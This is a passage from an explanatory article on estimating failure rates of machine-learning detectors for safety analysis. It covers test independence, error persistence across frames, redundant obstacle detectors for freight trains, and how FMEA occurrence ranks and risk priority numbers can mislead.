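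The type of failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares assessors who know only that a classifier failed with others who know whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss. Both need the same number of tests if no failures occur. After one failure, the better-informed assessor may need about a thousand times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence.

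If the assessor has set a minimum only for the total error rate, no number of successes can offset a single error of this type. A good classifier might never make such an error, so in the worst case one is enough to show that the classifier isn't good. That case is extreme, but it shows a practical problem with logs that record "failure" without the type: they can support a claim that the full record would not.

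The case for a low figure depends on whether the team can defend its prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simulation, the record of similar systems, and checks of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about driverless cars, describing how fairly high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount.

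Such confidence is hard to justify for the learned part. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a development method's past successes support confidence in the next product. If all n earlier products met their targets, and the assessor had no other opinion, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90% chance therefore requires eight earlier detectors, with good evidence that each met its target. A prior is easier to defend for the pressure mat, which is simple and has a long history.

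### When test cases count

In the rule of three, the n in 3/n is the number of independent tests. Two tests are independent if the result of one does not change the chance of failure in the other. Successive frames of one approach are clearly not independent, and separate approaches may not be either.

Suppose 20 volunteers walk up to the machine 500 times each. If the detector has trouble with one volunteer's jacket, it may miss that person again and again. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with

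effective number of tests = n / [1 + (c − 1) × r]

where c is the number of tests in each cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 10,000 approaches are worth about 1,700 independent ones. With 0.1, they are worth about 200.

Testing can produce no failures even when the problem exists. If 1 worker in 100 wears something the detector cannot recognise, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 volunteers does, however many approaches each one makes. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 different people, by the rule of three applied to people instead of approaches.

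Doubt about independence can make a long failure-free record less convincing. Salako and Muhammad modelled a classifier whose chance of failing depends on its previous result, and an assessor who is unsure whether its results are independent. As the failure-free run grows, the lowest justified confidence first rises and then falls towards zero. A long run without failures may mean only that the system has been in easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a similar model, in which one failure can make the next more or less likely.

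The tests must also be representative of use, as Wiesbrock's example of dogs and cats showed.

### Wiesbrock's model and its rule for ending tests

Wiesbrock's method for drawing representative tests for driverless trains starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear in the operating environment and their properties. For a railway, the list includes types of track, curves, signals, weather and people. Each property has a few classes, such as strong, moderate, weak or no wind, and every combination of classes is an abstract test case.

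The model then gives each combination a probability. There are too many probabilities to write down by hand, so the engineer specifies how common each class is on its own and the main dependencies between classes, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm turns this into a Bayesian network, which breaks a large joint probability into smaller conditional ones. The team draws random combinations from the network and builds a concrete test for each, usually in simulation because labelled recordings are expensive.

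Wiesbrock has two formulas for deciding how many tests are enough. The first sets the margin of error on the measured failure rate. The second controls two risks, that the test rejects a good system (α) and that it accepts a bad one (β):

n ≥ [z₁₋α × √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate, p is the rate the team expects, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to each risk. Wiesbrock takes p to be about half of p₀.

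With its mat, the person detector had to miss fewer than 5 people in 10,000. If the team expects half that rate and accepts a 5% risk each of passing a bad detector and failing a good one, the formula gives about 63,000 approaches, and the detector passes with up to 22 misses. The rule of three needs only 6,000 approaches, but a detector with the expected miss rate would fail that test 78% of the time, compared with 5% for the larger test.

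Wiesbrock's first formula breaks down for very rare failures. It calculates the margin of error from the measured failure rate, so if no test fails, the margin is zero and any number of tests satisfies the formula. The exact limits above do not have this problem and are safer when only a few tests fail.

Teams can also reweight old results to fit a new model of the environment, but the resulting estimate is less precise. For a site where half the approaches are backlit, reweighting the detector's existing results gives an estimated miss rate of about 0.0031. Because only 1,000 of the 10,000 approaches were backlit, this estimate is about as precise as one from 2,000 approaches recorded at the site.

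An average can also hide a group at higher risk. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system meets a limit of about 1 miss in 100 million overall but misses people with dark skin at twice that rate. Wiesbrock therefore wants the limit to hold for each group separately, which requires a full set of tests for each group.

The model is clearly better than collecting whatever pictures are available, because other people can inspect its assumptions and compare them with weather records or traffic counts. But it can't generate situations missing from the ontology. Similarly, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the measured error rates of detectors for unfamiliar inputs are valid only if the unfamiliar cases in the test resemble those the system will meet later, which nobody can check before deployment.

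### Drift and retraining

Evidence also goes out of date. The National Academies explain that training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become common. Developers of medical imaging systems often have this problem when they train a model at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital whose patients are very different, such as military veterans.

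Counting failures is a slow way to notice drift. The person detector misses roughly one person a month, so if its miss rate doubled, the team might need a year to be sure that the extra misses were not bad luck. Watching the inputs is much quicker. If the share of backlit approaches rises from 10% to 50%, a few days of recordings will show it.

Old evidence can keep some of its value when only the environment changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has worked through a winter without failure and now faces summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The car's 1,000 winter scenarios then provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Together with 200 summer scenarios, they raise the lowest justified confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds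 little. The method depends on the new conditions being no worse, so it would not help a car moving from summer into winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* points out that the statistical guidance in the IEC 61508 standard covers only software that has not changed at all. The guidance therefore excludes a retrained model. Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about bug fixes in ordinary programs supports this strictness. They argue that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long failure-free run can show that a fix has not done so.

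Frequent retraining therefore limits what an operating record can prove. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 machines continuously and retrains the model every three months, each version accumulates about 2.2 million hours. Even a record with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Yet the National Academies expect systems in open environments to need regular retraining, because they will keep encountering things that were not in the training data.

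The old model's results do not apply to the new model, but the team can reuse the recorded test cases. It can run the new model on all 10,000 approaches in an afternoon and calculate a new limit, as long as nobody used those recordings for training. Teams often break this condition by adding the 8 missed approaches to the training set. The new model will probably detect those 8 people, but detecting them is no longer evidence that it will detect others like them.

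### What a driverless fleet's mileage can bound

Driverless cars have some of the largest operating records of any learned system. In August 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Fleets have driven much further since, but the same arithmetic applies to any total.

Human driving in the United States results in a little over one death per 100 million miles. The table shows the upper limit on a fleet's death rate, at 95% confidence, if nobody had died.

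| Miles without a death | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 15 |
| 100 million | 3 |
| 300 million | 1 |
| 30 billion | 0.01 |

Average human drivers would have about an 80% chance of driving 20 million miles without a death, so a fleet's death-free record over that distance is very weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers. The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' example target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles, which is roughly a hundred times better than the human rate.

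Common events are much easier to measure. A type of minor crash that happens once in 500,000 miles would occur about 40 times in 20 million miles, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about a third. Using minor crashes to predict deaths requires a stable ratio between the two, and a learned system may have a different ratio from human drivers. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims that extrapolate the trend in disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over.

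The calculation assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same, but companies update their software and move into new cities while they accumulate miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the car's overall failure rate may still stay roughly constant as the learned parts change, if a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents. They call this only a first approximation, because a new model makes different mistakes and the subsystem may not catch them equally well.

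Fleet records are even less informative about one row of an FMEA worksheet, because a crash rate also depends on the car's backup sensors and on other drivers braking in time. A camera model could miss one pedestrian in 100 without causing a crash if the car's lidar, a laser sensor, detected every pedestrian. To estimate the camera model's miss rate, the company would have to compare the model's output with the lidar's at every encounter with a pedestrian.

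## When does a momentary error become a dangerous failure?

A momentary error becomes a dangerous failure when it lasts longer than the rest of the system can tolerate. A detector that misses someone in one camera frame usually has another chance to detect them a fraction of a second later, and the software that uses its output may compensate for the missed frame. The occurrence ranking should therefore apply to the failure "person missed until it is too late to stop the machine". The probability of this failure depends heavily on whether errors are isolated or consecutive.

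### How long an error can last

Suppose a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres a second and comes into the camera's view 2.4 metres from the moving parts. They will reach them in 1.5 seconds. The machine takes 1 second to stop, so the detector has half a second to detect the person, or five frames at 10 frames a second. Missing the person in four of the five frames does no harm, but if the detector misses them in all five, the machine will still be moving when they arrive.

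In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) counts a wrong output as a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it well enough to prevent an unsafe action. Burton wants safety requirements to state how many consecutive misclassifications the system can tolerate, because an average rate is too vague. For example, a detector that misses every hundredth frame has the same average error rate as one that misses everything for 36 seconds in every hour.

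Much of the tolerance comes from tracking software, which links detections across frames and estimates an object's position when a detection is missing. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which an automated car approaches a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. But a tracker can only maintain an object that the detector has already found, so there would be no nine-frame allowance if the detector had never found the stopped car.

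Tracking and filtering can also make a momentary error more dangerous. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracker that followed a non-existent object for 19 seconds, about 25 metres ahead of the car. Some systems avoid false alarms by waiting for several detections in a row before they act. If the machine above stopped only after three detections in a row, a single miss in the third of the five frames would be enough to cause an accident, because the five frames would no longer contain three detections in a row.

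### Five misses in a row

Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of frames. If each frame were independent of the others, the chance of missing all five would be

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

or 1 in 10 billion. At two approaches an hour, the machine would fail to stop for someone about once in 570,000 years. Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9. The chance becomes

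0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066

or 1 in 152, which means a failure every 76 hours. The detector misses 1% of frames in both cases, but the second result is 66 million times the first.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Chance of missing all five frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent frames) | 1 frame | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.1 frames | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 1 in 1,600 |
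| 0.9 | 10 frames | 1 in 152 |
| 1 | The whole approach | 1 in 100 |

Even slight persistence, with runs of misses lasting only 1.1 frames on average, makes the failure 10,000 times as likely as under independence. The last row is an upper limit, because the detector cannot miss all five frames more often than it misses the first. A team that knows nothing about persistence can therefore use the miss rate per frame as a cautious estimate of the miss rate per approach. It should measure that rate on frames in which people have just come into view, since the detector may find people harder to detect there than in the average frame.

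Assuming independence also exaggerates the benefit of a faster camera. At 20 frames a second, the half-second would contain ten frames, and the calculated chance of a miss in all ten would fall to 1 in 100 billion billion. But frames taken closer together are more alike, so their misses are less independent.

### Evidence that errors cluster

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) argues that detections at nearby moments are highly correlated, because lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector finds it. Trackers usually treat these detections as independent. In one example, a lidar detector loses a car for three frames, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. A tracker that was 99.9% sure the car existed, and gives each miss an independent 5% chance, ends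 up only 11% sure. If the tracker allows for persistent misses, it remains 87.5% sure. This change improved tracking with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tried, which is indirect evidence that real misses persist.

Oboril and colleagues have more direct evidence. They ran a lidar detector on 25,200 frames, or 1.4 hours of driving, and found 17 frames with a miss that could have caused a severe collision. These frames came from only three events. If they had been scattered at random, the chance that at least two would have been adjacent was about 1%. Some of the clustering comes from the definition of a severe miss, because an object dangerously close in one frame is usually still close in the next.

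Oboril and colleagues nevertheless treat every frame as a new situation in their calculation, which gives 12.1 severe misses an hour (the paper misprints the unit as "errors/second"). Counting events instead of frames gives 2.1 an hour. They acknowledge that their method counts one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames each, although the practical difference is large.

The effects of clustered errors are easier to measure than the clustering itself. *GateTrace* (2026) tested a system that counts people's crossings in videos of crowds. When the researchers deleted about half the observations at scattered moments, the system still found 90% of the crossings. When they deleted the same number in continuous blocks, it found 22%. The system's counting rules reset after a half-second gap, and 13 missing observations in a row are enough to exceed it. Similarly, in the driving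 simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than how often the system detected the vehicle ahead.

Measuring how long misses last requires labelled video, because separate photographs show only how often a detector misses people. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a study of adaptive traffic signals, instead takes a miss rate of 0.26 per frame from the detector's recall and uses it in a simulation. At that rate, the chance of missing a person in five frames in a row could be anywhere from about 0.001, if the frames are independent, to 0.26, if every miss continues through all five frames.

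An analyst can use labelled video to count how often one miss follows another. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) did this in *PEM* with public recordings of 1,000 driving scenes, calculating separate probabilities for each zone around the car and each level of occlusion (how much of the object is hidden). The recordings are labelled at only two frames a second, so they cannot show how errors develop within half a second.

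Persistent errors in position matter as well as persistent errors in detection. Piazzoni and colleagues ran 500 simulations of a pedestrian stepping into the road for each set of sensors. The car with only a camera came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, compared with none for the car with only lidar. Both systems detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera system misjudged where the pedestrian was.

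How long an error lasts also depends on its cause. Salay and colleagues point out that rain or snow can disturb each measurement of an oncoming car independently, whereas a problem with the car's reflective surface continues from one measurement to the next. In an FMEA, two causes with the same error rate per frame may therefore deserve very different occurrence rankings, because the reflective surface could be millions of times as likely as rain or snow to produce a miss lasting many frames.

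A program that monitors the detector might catch long misses, but the available monitors are weak. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one that looks for signs of missed objects in a lidar detector's internal signals. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 test frames. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor rated the frame with the miss as more suspicious 68.6% of the time when it examined single frames, and 70.4% when it examined short sequences. To catch 95% of the frames with misses, it would have to raise a false alarm on 76% of the frames without misses.

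### An obstacle detector for freight trains

A second detector can help even when the first one's error lasts, if the two do not fail together. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, a 2023 study by Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, calculates how much several detectors might help on freight trains that run without a crew at up to 120 km/h on open tracks. The hazard is that the system reports "no obstacle" when there is one.

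The study sets the tolerable rate of this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours, which it associates with SIL 3. It argues that this is strict enough because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would.

Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. A voter compares their outputs. It reports an obstacle if either channel does, and uses the shorter distance if their distances differ. If the channels disagree for a long time, the voter also signals an error.

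Gleirscher and colleagues assume in their fault tree for the missed obstacle that careful development has removed design faults from the ordinary hardware and software. That leaves transient or permanent hardware faults and classification errors. These can cause a missed obstacle in two main ways. Either the channels disagree and a transient fault makes the voter handle the disagreement wrongly, or both channels miss the obstacle at once.

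### The coupon-collector test

The calculation requires each classifier's probability of missing an obstacle. Estimating a very low probability by counting errors would take too many pictures, so the study proposes a test based on the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a set.

The analysts first divide the pictures that the neural network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two pictures belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output along the way. The analysts then draw pictures at random from a large collection of obstacles until every class has appeared at least once. If class i appears with probability pᵢ, the average number of draws is

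E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

where the product runs over all the classes. With ten equally common classes, it is about 29.

The network has missed any obstacle picture that fits none of the classes. If there are many such pictures, the developers retrain the network and start again. Otherwise, the analysts suppose that the network misses one more kind of obstacle, which turns up with probability pᵤ. They calculate how many rounds of drawing would almost certainly include it, and carry out that many. If it does not appear, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the list of classes is complete.

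This is a useful check that the test pictures have reached every class the network recognises, but analysts still need large samples. If the hidden kind of obstacle makes up 1 in 1,000 pictures, they need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. They will never draw a kind missing from the collection. The result also depends on finding the classes of a real network, which is a difficult mathematical problem.

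### From 4% to one in 3 billion hours

The study combines the classifiers with the rest of the system in a continuous-time Markov chain, a model that moves between states at set rates, with each move depending only on the current state. In each processing cycle, both channels take a picture, classify it and send the result to the voter, and any of these steps can go wrong. The simulated surroundings always present an obstacle or degraded data, such as a picture taken in dense fog, so the result is a probability per demand. A computer program derives a formula for this probability, and analysts can insert the classifiers' error rates later.

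The study's example assumes that each classifier misses 4% of obstacles, a figure that does not come from the coupon-collector test. The study cites published results suggesting that current classifiers would miss at least 2%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels of one module miss | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 per demand |
| Demands | 2 every 24 hours | 0.083 per hour |
| One module fails | 0.083 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
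| Three modules all fail | 0.083 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

For one module, the study reports a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which doesn't match the rate calculated from its own inputs. Both rates are hundreds of times higher than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore combine three modules with another voter, which brakes the train unless all three agree. An obstacle then goes unnoticed only if all six classifiers miss it, which would happen about once in 3 billion hours, a rate nearly 300 times lower than the target.

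The example is cautious in one respect, because it gives each classifier only one chance to recognise an obstacle. A real train would take many pictures as it approached. If errors were brief, the classifier would often recognise the obstacle in a later picture, in time for the train to brake.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) repeat the result in a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, and call the detector "already certifiable today" for slow freight trains. They consider crewless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now because existing obstacle detectors are reliable enough only up to 120 km/h. Their conclusion about freight trains is too strong unless someone shows that the six classifiers fail independently.

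### Six classifiers in the same snow

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that bad weather can affect every camera at once. They expect the sensors to detect it, since fog produces a series of identical pictures without shapes, and heavy snow looks like random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault and stop the train. This is plausible when a camera's view is completely obscured, but light snow may hide half an obstacle and leave a picture that looks normal.

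Suppose 1 obstacle in 20 is partly covered by snow. Each classifier misses 60% of these and 1% of the others, so it still misses about 4% overall. Even if the classifiers err independently for each kind of obstacle, the chance that all six miss is about

0.05 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.0023

With two demands a day, the train would miss an obstacle about once in 5,000 hours, roughly 2,000 times the tolerable rate. Gaps in shared training data can have the same effect on the three networks. The conventional channels may do better because they don't use training data, but they still need to detect the obstacle's outline.

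Engineers allow for shared hardware failures with a common-cause factor, β, which is the share of one unit's failures that affect all the units together. The same idea gives a simple test of the freight-train result. If a share β of one module's misses also affects the other two, the hazard rate is at least

0.083 × 0.0016 × β per hour

To meet the target of 10⁻⁷, β must be below 0.00075, so at most about 1 in 1,300 of a module's misses may be shared. Engineers often assume a β of a few per cent for duplicated hardware. Even a β of 1% would make the rate for the trains 13 times the target.

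The study proposes a statistical test of whether the two classifiers in a module are independent. For each picture, a program identifies the pixels that were essential to each classifier's decision. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two patterns of pixels are related across many pictures. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

This is an odd way to test for shared errors. Two good classifiers should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their patterns may be related even if their errors are not. Two classifiers may also rely on different parts of a picture and still both fail in snow. Passing the test would show only that the analysts found no relationship.

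Counting joint misses is more direct. If two classifiers each miss 4% of obstacles, both should miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacle pictures if their errors are independent, and 400 if they fail on exactly the same pictures. For the whole system, the team could test all six classifiers together without assuming independence. The target allows about 1.2 joint misses per million obstacles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 2.5 million independent, representative obstacles without a joint miss. One train meeting two obstacles a day would need 3,400 years to encounter that many, so the team would need a very large collection of recordings.

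The railway standard EN 50129 is also a formal obstacle because it accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, as Gleirscher and colleagues note. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products that allows an analysis to include systematic failures caused by imperfect learning.

### Component fault and deficiency trees

Fault trees for large systems are hard to maintain, and they usually leave out the weaknesses of learned models. Zeller describes a method meant to solve both problems in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*. A component fault tree gives each component its own small tree, which shows how failures at its inputs or inside it lead to failures at its outputs. Engineers connect the trees the same way as the components, and can reuse a component's tree in another project.

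A component fault and deficiency tree adds deficiencies to a component fault tree. Zeller defines a deficiency as a weakness combined with the conditions that trigger it. For the person detector, the weakness might be too few crouching people in the training data, and the trigger might be somebody crouching near the machine. The tree can show how a deficiency in the model and a hardware fault elsewhere combine to cause an accident.

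Zeller's case study is a small rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. Ultrasonic sensors measure distances, a neural network called YOLO detects pedestrians in the camera image, and another component combines the results. The team built trees for two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and used them to find the smallest combinations of failures and deficiencies that could cause each one. If a combination had only one member, nothing else would protect against that failure or deficiency.

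The method helped specialists divide up the work and find where safeguards were missing. It did not produce a failure rate because, according to Zeller, there is no way to quantify deficiencies yet, though Bayesian networks might provide one. Zeller also suggests that it is sometimes better to show weaknesses and triggers separately. This would help with an occurrence ranking, because the team could then count just the triggers.

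The team would still need to specify how long an error must last to count as a dangerous failure. The fault tree should have separate events for missing a pedestrian for one frame and missing a pedestrian until the rover can no longer brake in time. Only the second event belongs directly under "collision".

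## How does an estimated rate become a rank, and what does the rank hide?

To turn an estimated failure rate into an occurrence rank, an analyst chooses a scale, converts the rate to that scale's unit, and finds the row that contains it. The rank can depend more on the scale than on the system. The person detector that missed 8 of 10,000 approaches gets a rank of 4 on one published scale and 10 on another, so the worksheet should always show the rate and its unit beside the rank.

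### The same detector at rank 4 and rank 10

Radiotherapy has a convenient scale for failures per demand, from a 2016 report in which Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine adapted FMEA to cancer treatment. The occurrence scale uses percentages, as does the detection scale, which ranks the share of failures that nobody catches. *Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac using risk matrix* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lists the cut-offs.

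| Rank | Occurrence: how often the failure happens | Detection: share of failures that go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.01% | up to 0.01% |
| 2 | up to 0.02% | up to 0.2% |
| 3 | up to 0.05% | up to 0.5% |
| 4 | up to 0.1% | up to 1% |
| 5 | up to 0.2% | up to 2% |
| 6 | up to 0.5% | up to 5% |
| 7 | up to 1% | up to 10% |
| 8 | up to 2% | up to 15% |
| 9 | up to 5% | up to 20% |
| 10 | above 5% | above 20% |

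The detector's miss rate of 0.0008 per approach is 0.08%, so it ranks 4.

To use the FAMU-FSU card, which counts failed items over their design life, the team has to convert misses per approach into machines that ever miss someone. With two approaches an hour and ten years of continuous operation, each machine has about 175,000 approaches and the detector misses about 140 of them. Practically every machine fails at least once, and the detector ranks 10. If the team also counts the pressure mat, which catches 99% of the misses, each machine still has 1.4 dangerous misses on average. The share of machines with at least one is

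1 − e^(−1.4) ≈ 0.75

or 750 per 1,000. Rank 10 starts at 100 per 1,000. To rank 4 on the card even with the mat, the detector could miss only about 1 approach in 1.75 million.

Both ranks are correct, because the 4 describes one approach and the 10 describes a machine's whole life. It would be a mistake to read 0.08% as "0.8 per 1,000" and look that up on the card, which would treat each approach as a separate car and give a 3 or a 4.

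Scales in the same unit can differ too. Kalavagunta, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?*, also use percentages, but their table lists 0.05% for rank 4 and 0.40% for rank 5. If these are upper limits, the detector ranks 5. But they seem to have rounded to the nearest listed value, since they gave a test that failed 80 times in 3,371 (2.4%) a rank of 8, for which the table lists 2%. Rounding the same way puts the detector back at 4. A worksheet therefore has to state both which scale the team used and how they read it.

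### When the upper limit falls in another row

The detector's measured miss rate, 0.08%, ranks 4 on the Task Group 100 scale, but the 95% upper confidence limit, 0.144%, ranks 5. The team should use the 5 and record both ranks. The entry might read: "O = 5 (4 at the measured rate). 8 misses in 10,000 approaches, 0.08%, 95% upper limit 0.144%. Task Group 100 scale, per approach, before the mat." If the two ranks are far apart, more testing may lower the rank the team uses without any change to the detector.

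Ma and colleagues ranked occurrence without calculating an upper limit on the failure rate in their study of how often to check a radiotherapy machine with a built-in MRI scanner. They used 18 months of records, covering 360 working days. The indicator for the angle of the machine's rotating arm was out of tolerance on one day, or 0.278% of the time, which they ranked 6. The upper limit for that rate is about 1.3%, which is rank 8. Ma and colleagues gave the other five items rank 2, meaning a rate of at most 0.02%, because none had ever failed. But 360 days without a failure show only that the rate is below about 0.8%, which is rank 7.

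The difference between 6 and 2, which came entirely from a single bad day, affected how often Ma and colleagues recommended checking each item. They recommended checking the angle indicator every week and one of the five items every two months, even though the two had the same severity scores.

Ranks also hide large differences at the ends of the scale. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 and one that misses 1 in 10 million both rank 1. At the other end, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 would both rank 10 for wrong answers in the 2025 AA-Omniscience test, although GPT-5 gave more than twice as many. The high end matters more for learned systems because many fail more than 5% of the time on hard inputs.

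Splitting a row into causes also lowers the ranks. The detector's 6 backlit misses and 2 daylight misses are 0.06% and 0.02% of all 10,000 approaches, which rank 4 and 2. If the team found a separate cause for each miss, it would have eight rows at 0.01%, all ranked 1, even though the detector still misses 8 people. So the team should also rank the total for the failure mode.

### What published AI analyses count

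Many published ranks are not calculated, even when records exist. In *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to generate an initial plan*, a radiotherapy team saw a chart of 210 errors found in about 5,000 checks before scoring occurrence, but did not formally link the scores to the chart.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) had no failure data when they applied Task Group 100's method in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*. They analysed a generic hospital workflow in which a physician interprets a model's output, for example from a search for tumours in scans. Their highest-scoring row lists "faulty model prediction" as the failure mode and "non-robust model" as the cause, meaning that small changes in the scan can disrupt the model's answers. They scored it 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which gives an RPN of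 240.

Mercolli and colleagues chose the 3 by judgement, reasoning that nobody was likely to feed the model deliberately altered scans and that ordinary variation would not affect it much. They warn readers not to reuse the values in a real analysis. A rank of 3 corresponds to at most 1 failure in 2,000 scans, which is optimistic given that they say one has to assume the model is "inherently vulnerable and unreliable". If the row also includes ordinary missed tumours, few models would achieve that rate.

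Converting the ranks to percentages also reveals an inconsistency. The three causes of a faulty prediction rank 1, 2 and 3, so together they can affect at most 0.08% of scans. Adding the worksheet's two causes of faulty data transfer raises that limit to 0.19%, yet the next step of the workflow lists "faulty ML output" as a cause with an occurrence rank of 6, which means 0.2% to 0.5%. The mismatch is harmless in an illustration, but a team that wrote percentages next to its ranks would notice it.

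The journal version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024), keeps the row but words the detection scale differently. It gives a 10 only to failures that people detect at most 20% of the time, whereas the 2022 paper gives a 10 to any failure with more than a 20% chance of going undetected. If a physician catches 70% of the model's errors, those errors would get a 10 on the 2022 scale and a better score under the 2024 wording.

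The "ML FMEA", which the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the inspection firm TÜV Rheinland introduced in 2025, covers model development. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and list ways each step can go wrong. One row, for data preparation, lists poor handling of missing values as a cause and a standard cleaning procedure as the control. The template supplies failure modes, causes and controls, but users have to rate severity, occurrence and detection themselves, as in any process FMEA.

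An occurrence rank in this worksheet would most naturally count training runs. Suppose a team finds a data-preparation mistake in 1 run out of 20. That 5% rate gives rank 9 on the Task Group 100 scale, but the rank does not measure how often the finished model misses people, because one mistake might barely change the miss rate while another might double it. A low rank is also hard to justify. A team that retrains every three months has four runs a year, so by the rule of three it would need 75 years without a mistake to claim that fewer than 1 in 100 runs contain one.

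The ML FMEA is still a good checklist for finding causes, such as labellers who overlook crouching people, but its ranks need to stay in a separate worksheet from the ranks for the model's outputs. Schmitt and colleagues leave a worked demonstration to future work.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes the third example, an "AI-FMEA". It lists twelve failure modes, including drift, made-up content, unsafe actions by AI agents and information lost when one agent passes work to another. For each failure mode, it gives typical causes, warning signs, controls and the level at which the failure arises (a component, an agent's working loop, its conduct, or a network of agents and the people who govern it). It has no columns for severity, occurrence or detection.

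That seems sensible for now, because Pan and colleagues argue that most incident records cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Incident collections rarely record exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could have happened, such as miles, hours of work or calls to software tools. The researchers show why exposure matters with data from driverless-car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox reported 58, but Waymo had 0.083 per 1,000 miles and Zoox had 0.593. A team that ranked the companies by incident count would give Waymo the higher occurrence rank, although its rate was about a seventh of Zoox's.

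### Why the product of ranks misleads

Ranks are ordinal, so they put failure rates in order without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying them to get a risk priority number (RPN) treats them as measurements. Lowering an occurrence rank from 2 to 1 halves the RPN, and so does lowering it from 8 to 4. On the Task Group 100 scale, the first change halves the highest failure rate the rank allows, while the second cuts it from 2% to 0.1%, a factor of 20.

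The product can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose two failures are equally severe, and the first has an occurrence rank of 4 and a detection rank of 4, for a product of 16. At the limits of those ranks, it happens undetected in 0.1% × 1% = 0.001% of cases. The second has an occurrence rank of 1 and a detection rank of 10, for a product of only 10. If it is never detected, it can go unnoticed in 0.01% of cases, ten times as many as the first.

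Failures with equal products can pose very different risks. The medical row reaches 240 with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 3. A failure with a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and the same detection score also reaches 240, but it does minor harm in up to 2% of cases instead of serious harm in up to 0.05%. A hospital would probably respond to the serious failure by adding a second reader and to the minor one by updating the software.

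There is also no agreed value at which an RPN becomes unacceptable. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, reviewed 62 studies and found thresholds for "high risk" ranging from 20 to 300, most commonly 100. They conclude that RPNs should not be compared between hospitals, because scoring methods differ and both occurrence and detection depend on local procedures. Many of the studies added a separate severity threshold so that a catastrophic failure would get attention whatever its RPN.

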